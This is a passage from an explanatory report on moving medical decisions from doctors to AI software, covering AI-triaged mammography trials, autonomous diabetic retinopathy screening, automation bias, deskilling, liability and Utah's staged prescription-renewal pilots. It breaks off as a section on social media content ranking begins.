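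The score also influenced how radiologists read the mammograms, as the researchers intended. A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should raise fewer false alarms there, and one who knows that it is more common among high-scoring mammograms should miss fewer cancers. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", but it is beneficial only when the score is right. If a mammogram showing cancer scores 3, only one radiologist reads it, and she does so knowing that the low score makes cancer unlikely.

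In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. About one in eight scored below 10 and so would have had a single reader. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%. The newer version is better, but a software update can change which women get a second reader without anyone at the clinic deciding that it should. Strictly speaking, MASAI's results apply only to the older version.

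### What the Swedish trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results, adding the cancers diagnosed after screening.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
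| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The last row is a 44% cut in reading work. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed and tend to be more dangerous than the ones it finds.

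The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything up to 20% more as no worse. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The improvement was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers and missed about 82 in the AI group, and found 262 and missed about 93 in the other group. The AI group therefore had about 65 more known cancers in total, although women were assigned to the groups at random and both should have had roughly the same number. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later without AI, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those also raises sensitivity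 but exposes women to treatment they didn't need.

Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

This is strong evidence on the narrower question of whether a programme can safely drop the second reader for most women. But it comes from 16 radiologists at one reading centre, who used one brand of X-ray machine and already recalled few women. They also needed more than two years' experience to read alone. A programme with less experienced staff could get worse results from the same software. RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, reported that Lång, who led the trial, called for continuous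 monitoring wherever AI is introduced.

### An eye test that no specialist reads

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to test for the disease in ordinary doctors' offices. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to diagnose a disease without a clinician also interpreting the image.

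A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The program first checks that the images are good enough to use. Separate detectors then look for signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. If the program detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient goes to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient comes back for another test in a year.

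*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs for the system had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and a scan of each retina. Three expert readers graded these by majority vote. The comparison was demanding because the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the system did.

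Both sets of results were usable for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. About one in 23 of the people it cleared had more than mild retinopathy, but it detected all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form in which abnormal new blood vessels grow. After a correction for the deliberate recruitment of people with poorly controlled diabetes, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7% against a target of 82.5%.

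These figures exclude 33 people whose photographs were too poor for the software to give a result, and 10 of them had the disease. They also exclude 40 people who had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is below the target.

A fair comparison also has to consider what patients would get without the AI. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Many patients would get no examination. A review in Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial of young people with diabetes in which everyone offered the AI test at their clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, a study of 3,745 adults at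 Johns Hopkins, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) also found that more at-risk patients reached eye care when AI made the referral. They did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the patients could explain part of that result.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision, which sets narrow limits on the software's authority. The software may test only people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. If it can't produce a result even after drops have widened the pupils, the patient must see a specialist. The FDA also required the maker to define in advance how large a software change would require a new application.

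The system does not look for other eye diseases. In the trial, it cleared six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with signs that can point to macular degeneration. A specialist looking at the same eyes might have noticed these signs. The sensitivity figure does not reflect this drawback of removing the specialist.

The company, now Digital Diagnostics, sells the system as LumineticsCore. The permitted uses are the same, and American insurers pay for the test under its own billing code. More than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to the maker's figure cited in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). On its product page, *LumineticsCore*, the company advertises the system's specificity in the trial as having "avoided 91% of unnecessary specialty visits."

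### Where AI may report without a doctor

Several other systems now have permission to report some results without a doctor reading the image.

| System | What it may settle alone | Where | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether a person with diabetes needs an eye specialist | US, since 2018 | Trial with 900 people |
| EyeArt | The same | US, since 2020 | 95.5% sensitivity in its own trial, then a test on 30,000 people in English screening |
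| AEYE-DS | The same | US | Three studies with over 1,200 people |
| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray is normal | 32 European countries, since 2022 | Comparison with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays |
| Vara | That a screening mammogram is normal | 32 European countries, since September 2026 | Study of 463,094 women, with radiologists still reading |

Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), who include employees of the company that makes AEYE-DS, ran the three studies of that system reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. ChestLink issues a final report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal. Its maker expected this to automate between 15% and 40% of a hospital's daily reporting (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). The British comparison described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates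 commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* tested how well ChestLink agreed with clinicians. Their agreement can't show whether the patients whom both cleared stayed well.

The news about Vara comes from *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). The largest study of the company's software, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was done in Germany. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used the AI and 5.7 when they did not. Two radiologists still read each mammogram and chose when to use the AI, so the study supports Vara as an aid but did not test using it without a radiologist reading the mammogram.

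European certification allows a company to sell a system for a given use, but doesn't oblige hospitals or national screening programmes to use it that way. The system can be sold for that use in 32 countries, but this gives little indication of how many patients get such reports.

In every row, the software either clears people or sends them on to a specialist. None of these systems can confirm a disease and start treatment. A false alarm therefore reaches a human who can correct it, but a missed case may go unnoticed until the patient's next test or first symptoms. The *Retinal Physician* review describes an English evaluation of eye-screening software that addressed this problem by having people grade all the positive cases and a random 10% of the negative ones.

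The same review shows how much systems for one task can differ. When researchers ran seven eye-screening algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A later English test of eight certified systems covered about 200,000 screening visits. All eight found at least 95.8% of the most dangerous cases, close to or better than the human graders' 96.4%. But a hospital can't tell from certification alone how well a system will perform on other measures. The share of healthy people flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%, and the reduction in human graders' caseload ranged from 77% for the best system to 26% for the worst.

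Evidence about AI's effect on patients' health is even scarcer. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that researchers had evaluated three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

### Does a doctor's final say add accuracy?

Letting a doctor overrule the software can make the result less accurate, although people often assume it must make the result safer. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrules it in ten. Her changes improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct errors, because each of the others turns a right answer into a wrong one. If she chose the ten cases at random, accuracy would fall to 82% on average.

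*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. A likely reason is that a person who is worse at the task will usually also be worse at spotting the AI's errors. The finding also suggests that giving people the final say will become harder to justify on accuracy alone as the AI improves.

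Doctors can also err by accepting bad advice, and the effect can be large. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

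Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73%, while those who got the unaltered advice scored 85%. Both experiments used far more errors than a good screening system makes, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

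The Swedish radiologists, by contrast, were instructed to recall the 655 women the software put in its extra-high-risk group, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, or about 255. If frequent departures from the software's advice are a sign that doctors hold effective authority, these radiologists held it over recalls.

The radiologists were probably right in most of these cases. The AI group had only about 82 interval cancers, so at least four in five of the 400 women they declined to recall had no cancer diagnosed before the next round. The true share is probably much higher, because fewer than half of interval cancers in the Norwegian study had scored 10. Recalling all 400 women would have raised the number of recalls by more than a third. The radiologists spared many women an unnecessary test, but we can't tell from these counts whether every refusal was wise, because a missed cancer is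 much worse than an unnecessary recall.

Several things may explain the difference from the experiments. The Swedish radiologists read each mammogram before they saw the marks, they later learned what happened to the women they recalled, and they knew that most women with a high score don't have cancer. The figures show that radiologists can reject a false alarm, but not how often they catch a cancer that the software scored as low risk, where a reader following the score would do nothing. MASAI had no group in which AI read alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds overall.

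The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks features in an image for a doctor to judge. The best-known evidence of harm also comes from colonoscopy.

### When the skill is gone

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight these growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three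 months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out growths, but the study was observational and compared different patients before and after. The researchers adjusted for some differences, such as age and sex, but could not rule out others. Critics also pointed out that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the later period, so tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths with or without AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention without the software's highlights, which would be easier to reverse. A stronger study would follow the same doctors for longer and compare them with doctors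 who never got the AI.

Even a temporary loss of skill makes it harder for a hospital to take authority back from the software. The hospital can switch the software off at any time, but if its doctors now find fewer growths than they did before it arrived, doing so would leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. The hospital would then have a reason to keep even a disappointing system. Bainbridge's remedy of regular periods of manual work would help, and would also show the hospital how well its doctors currently do alone, which it needs to know before deciding whether to switch the software off.

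Staffing cuts can have the same effect even if radiologists keep their skills. A breast screening programme that adopts the Swedish procedure and cuts its radiologists' hours to match would need about 79% more readings to return to double reading. It could not quickly find enough radiologists to do them, especially in a country that adopted AI because it had too few.

The procedure could also affect how new radiologists learn. If only experienced readers may work alone, beginners will mostly read the highest-scoring 7% of mammograms, which get two readers. In the trial, beginners could still read ordinary mammograms from the group without AI. Once every mammogram goes through the software, a programme would have to set aside some ordinary ones for beginners, which would take up some of the time it had saved.

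### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

The maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability for the AI's performance, according to the commentary *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*. The American Medical Association (AMA) reported that the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, told it that doctors who use the system are outsourcing the decision to it, so its creator should be responsible for its mistakes. The AMA recommends that developers of autonomous AI accept liability and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening*. This matches responsibility to authority quite well, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the software's errors.

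*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement exceptional, however, and the arrangement covers only part of what can go wrong. The FDA's conditions make the clinic responsible for acting on a positive result and for retesting or referring patients who get no result. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, notes that developers may also negotiate a cap on their total liability to a hospital.

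When AI only assists, most legal experts still hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). That is reasonable if the doctor can judge independently. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that doctors, especially inexperienced ones, are less able to do so than the law assumes.

The law may also discourage doctors from overriding the software. Saenz and colleagues discuss eight scenarios drawn up by legal scholars, who expected a doctor to risk liability in only two. In one, the software correctly recommends standard care and the doctor ignores it. In the other, it wrongly recommends non-standard care and the doctor follows it. In experiments, mock jurors often excused the doctor in the second case. If real juries do the same, agreeing with the software is the safest legal choice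 for a doctor. Hospitals would then be paying for an independent check by people with a good reason not to disagree. Few real cases have tested any of this.

The Swedish procedure creates a less visible problem, which is working out who is responsible when a cancer is missed. Suppose the software scores a woman's cancer as 4, and the one radiologist who reads her mammogram misses it. The record shows that the radiologist cleared a woman with cancer. Under the old system, a second radiologist would also have read the mammogram and might have seen the cancer. The first radiologist didn't choose to work alone on that case, and she had a score in front of her that made cancer seem unlikely. The people who chose the software and set the cut-off for a second reader had at least as much influence on the outcome. To hold them to account, an investigator would need a record of the score, the software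 version, the cut-off in force that day and who approved it.

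## Prescriptions: Utah's staged transfer from doctors to AI

The diagnostic systems leave treatment to doctors. But in December 2025, Utah began letting software renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written, according to Fortune (2026). The software comes from Doctronic, a company whose AI health assistant answers patients' questions online. Utah planned to hand over the renewal decision in three stages, with doctors checking less at each stage. It also published the contract.

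### What Utah let the software do

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI. The agency that regulates the company's field must also sign the agreement, and for medicine that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The Office, the Division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

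The Division promised not to enforce three sets of rules against these renewals. The most important are the rules against practising without a licence, since software can't hold one. The Division also relaxed its telehealth rules, so the software doesn't have to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient, as a doctor working online must. Finally, it agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised. Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue still apply.

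Suppose a man in rural Utah has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He proves his identity online and photographs the bottle. The software matches the name, then checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. He answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It can't change his dose or start a new drug, and after a limited number of renewals he has to see a clinician. He pays $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

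The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to antidepressants, and the Office has since removed two. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company also left out injectable drugs. These exclusions deal mainly with abuse and misuse, but some of the remaining drugs can do serious harm, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Running out of either may lead to a stroke, and continuing to take it despite signs of bleeding may be equally dangerous.

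The software must pass a case to a Utah-licensed doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for these handoffs but doesn't specify them. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong.

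Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests the software approved and declined, and how often doctors agreed with its decisions. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients "of which Participant becomes aware", so it doesn't have to look for harm. The doctor who first prescribed the drug is well placed to notice a problem but may not know about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company relies on patients to tell their own doctors, although it sends its data to Surescripts.

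### The three stages

In stage one, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The plan was to drop this requirement eventually, but it still applied in January, when Fortune reported that the AI needed no doctor. In stage two, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards. In stage three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

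Under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for 1,000 patients before any sampling starts. Two published accounts get this wrong. Fierce Healthcare describes stage two as a check of 10% of cases, and Dinsmore says a sample of about 10% comes directly after stage one.

The agreement originally set stage one at 250 patients in total, regardless of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now leaves stage one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. Dinsmore's figure of 250 renewals per drug class matches the revised rule.

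The revision improves on the original rule, which would have let the software start renewing blood thinners without prior approval after 250 patients, even if none of them took one. If the groups are the nine drug classes on the agreement's list, the full list now requires 2,250 checked prescriptions. One drawback is that the revision counts prescriptions instead of patients, so someone who takes three blood pressure drugs can count three times. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

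Engin asks for performance benchmarks before an organisation moves from full checking to sampling. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks, so the Office has to judge what is good enough after it has seen the results. Doctronic has a strong reason to press for an early move to sampling, since $4 would hardly pay for a doctor to check each renewal. A separate agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, does set pass marks. Doctors must agree with Legion's software on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and then on 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

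### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor without recommending renewal, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. These percentages give the following counts per 1,000 requests.

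| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second would have renewed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Passed the case on | The AI was right to do so | 193 |
| Passed the case on | The AI was too cautious | 87 |

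The first doctor therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. Most disagreements arose because the AI was too cautious, which the Office considers appropriate in a new system.

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the 97% figure and called the results "very reasonable". But the state calculated that figure in a way that could only favor the AI. A second doctor reviewed the 65 cases where the first had doubts and sided with the AI in about two thirds of them. No second doctor reviewed the 655 cases that the first had approved. If second doctors had questioned 5% of those, both doctors would have approved about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

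All of these reviewers were Doctronic's doctors, and their employer's business depends on the software moving to the next stage. This is the kind of incentive Laux warns about, though it doesn't mean the reviewers were dishonest. The Office has begun an independent evaluation. Its slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

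### Why agreement is not an error rate

Agreeing with doctors as often as they agree with each other is a reasonable first test, but the software could pass it and still make dangerous mistakes, because the reviewing doctor judges each case from the information the AI collected. Lisinopril, for example, occasionally makes the lips and tongue swell, which can block the airway. If the AI never asks about swelling, or misunderstands the answer, the doctor reads a reassuring summary and approves the prescription. The report then counts their shared mistake as agreement.

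High agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests are safe. If 95 of every 100 patients who ask for a renewal should get it, a program that approved everyone would agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time but catch none of the dangerous cases. But some disagreements aren't the AI's errors, since a doctor who asks for another blood test may be more cautious than most.

The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar objection in a June letter to the licensing board. It argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the software is safe to use on its own, and asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence first. A better test would have doctors interview a sample of patients from scratch, without seeing the AI's conclusion, and then track which of them ended up in hospital.

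The evidence from before the launch had the same weakness, because it also measured agreement with clinicians. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 online urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but these visits were for new complaints, not renewals.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. These results are mildly reassuring, but a doctor had approved every renewal, so they show little about what would happen without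 that approval.

### What 250 clean cases can rule out

Even if reviewers could recognise every serious error, 250 cases would be too few to rule out rare ones. Let *p* be the true share of renewals that contain a serious error. The chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is

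*p ≈ 3/n*

After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, or one in 83. If the next 1,000 cases were also clean, this upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 400. Showing that serious errors affect fewer than one renewal in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean cases.

Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on the drug. If one patient in 83 gets vitamin D tablets he no longer needs, the harm is trivial. The same rate of serious errors with blood thinners would be alarming, and 250 clean cases can't rule it out. The revised rule requires doctors to check each group of medicines, but the bound for each group is still 1.2%.

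Later sampling is unlikely to catch rare harms either. If the software renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month in stage three and made a serious error in one of every 10,000, it would make two or three serious errors a year. Reviewers who check 5–10% of renewals would most likely see none of them. Sampling is a good way to notice that the software has become much worse, but to catch rare harms the state would need reports from hospitals, pharmacists and patients' own doctors.

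The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 2.4%. It applies only to the version of the software that they checked. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often doctors had found it too cautious. That might well help patients, but the earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new version. The FDA set limits on changes to the eye-screening software, but Doctronic's agreement has no rule for restarting the count after an update. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of such "scope creep".

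Few doctors could show an error rate for their own renewals, and Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' health records, it judged the software against the information that clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Patients who can't get a renewal in time may also come to harm, so the AI could make some errors and still leave patients better off overall. To find out whether it does, the state would have to compare the AI's users with similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way. The agreement doesn't provide for that comparison, and three months in, the Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

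### Whose name is on the prescription

Each renewal goes out under the name and licence of a Doctronic doctor, so on paper the doctor has authorised it. From stage two on, however, the software makes the decision, and the doctor doesn't have to see the renewal before the patient gets the drug.

The Office says in its FAQ that licensed professionals are responsible for what the software does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". That doesn't fit well with the contract, in which the Division agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against doctors who only let their names be used on the AI's renewals. This is fair to the doctors, who can't answer for a decision they never saw. But a pharmacist or patient who reads a doctor's name on the label could easily believe that the doctor had considered the case and would have to answer for it.

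Harmed patients can sue Doctronic itself, and the agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and running the system, but Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. According to the FAQ, every company in the programme must have insurance or self-insurance that covers the AI, but Doctronic's signed agreement has no such clause. The physician Saag says in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* that the company did get malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. The state later listed changes to Doctronic's terms and conditions, meant to clarify liability, among its improvements to the pilot.

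### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The board also argued that renewals are not routine, because a doctor should check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Without these checks, it said, a patient who keeps renewing may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

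The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two agencies replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They described the board as advisory. The board had accused the state of acting out of public view, and the agencies made the same accusation in return. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, which in their view sidestepped the state's open-meetings law.

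The state's answer on safety was sound for stage one, but it didn't address the board's fears about the later stages, when no doctor would approve renewals in advance. The state also didn't explain why nobody had told the board, although there was time to do so between the signing in October and the pilot's announcement in January.

The state has the better case on formal entitlement, because the legislature gave the Office its power and the Division, which the board advises, signed the agreement. This is close to the democratic authorisation that Stone and Mittelstadt favour. But the state left the board out, so the doctors who advise it on medical licensing could not challenge the state's reasons before the launch.

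The board didn't get the suspension it wanted, but the Office has since set up a joint working group with the board, which now reviews new proposals before approval. The state also tightened its requirements on health records and continuity of care, and arranged for outsiders to validate Doctronic's data. It put Mello, one of the pilot's critics, on its healthcare advisory group.

Utah could waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA not changing its position.

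### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah announced several new health pilots along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In two of them, August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Neither had started by 8 October. Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest, with software that diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

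When a prescription is renewed, a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's software works from photographs of the face and structured answers. In its later stages, a patient may start treatment before any doctor has looked at the case, so if the spots are a different condition, the software has to detect that without a doctor's help.

In return, the state has kept the task very narrow. Nolla can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments, not pills. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The three renewal and acne pilots with known stages compare as follows, with Doctronic's terms taken from its signed agreement.

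| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing 192 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for mild acne |
| Doctor approves each one | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each one afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 cases | 500 patients |
| Sampling after that | 5–10% a month | Ongoing, plus checks after incidents | Weekly |
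| Agreement required | Not specified | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95% |

The 95% figure comes from the Office's general rules for such pilots, which differ in other ways from ASCO AI in Oncology's account of Nolla. The rules require two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage, and they require the software to perform well over "hundreds of cases" before it advances. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one doctor and a first stage of 100 patients.

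By the 3/*n* rule, the serious error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean cases, and 0.5% after 600. That is weak evidence, but it is much less worrying for a skin cream than for a blood thinner, which also makes the lower bar for agreement easier to accept. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use, a figure with the same limits as Doctronic's. Its chief medical adviser is also on the team of doctors overseeing the pilot, so Utah has again let a company's own people check its software. The state now plans to have outside auditors examine the decision logs too.

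The newer rules make an important improvement by automatically requiring doctors to approve every prescription again after a severe adverse event or a critical failure. The company must also tell the state within 24 hours. Doctronic's signed agreement has no automatic return to doctor approval. The Office can demand a plan from the company or end the pilot, but officials have to decide to do so, perhaps on incomplete evidence.

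Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the same federal questions, including whether the software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. The state has asked the licensing board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

### Whether Doctronic has moved on

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in stage one about seven months into the pilot, and the American College of Physicians said doctors were still reviewing its renewals in late June. There is no clear public evidence that it has advanced since. On 25 November 2026, the Office's FAQ listed the revised conditions for reaching stage two but did not report that any group of medicines had met them.

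It is also unclear whether the agreement is still in force, because its 12-month term ended in late October. The FAQ still listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026. It stated that the Office would decide on any continuation but didn't mention one being granted. The signed contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ states that two are allowed. If the Office granted none, Doctronic has lost its protection from the state's licensing rules.

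An expiry date makes authority easier to withdraw, because the authority lapses unless officials extend it. Laux's periodical mandates work similarly for overseers. In practice, though, stopping gets harder as the transfer progresses. In stage one, doctors still review every request and could continue. After several years of stage three, Utah could face the same staff shortage as a breast screening programme trying to bring back its second readers.

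## Content curation: automated ranking and removal on social platforms

Utah could start by having a doctor approve every prescription renewal, but social media companies have never been able to have a person approve most of their software's decisions. When someone opens TikTok or Facebook, software picks the posts and their order, and no employee checks the result before the user sees it. Software and human reviewers share the work of deciding which posts to remove. Users can usually appeal when a video is removed, but they may never find out that the software ranked a video too low for anyone to notice.

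### What each user sees first

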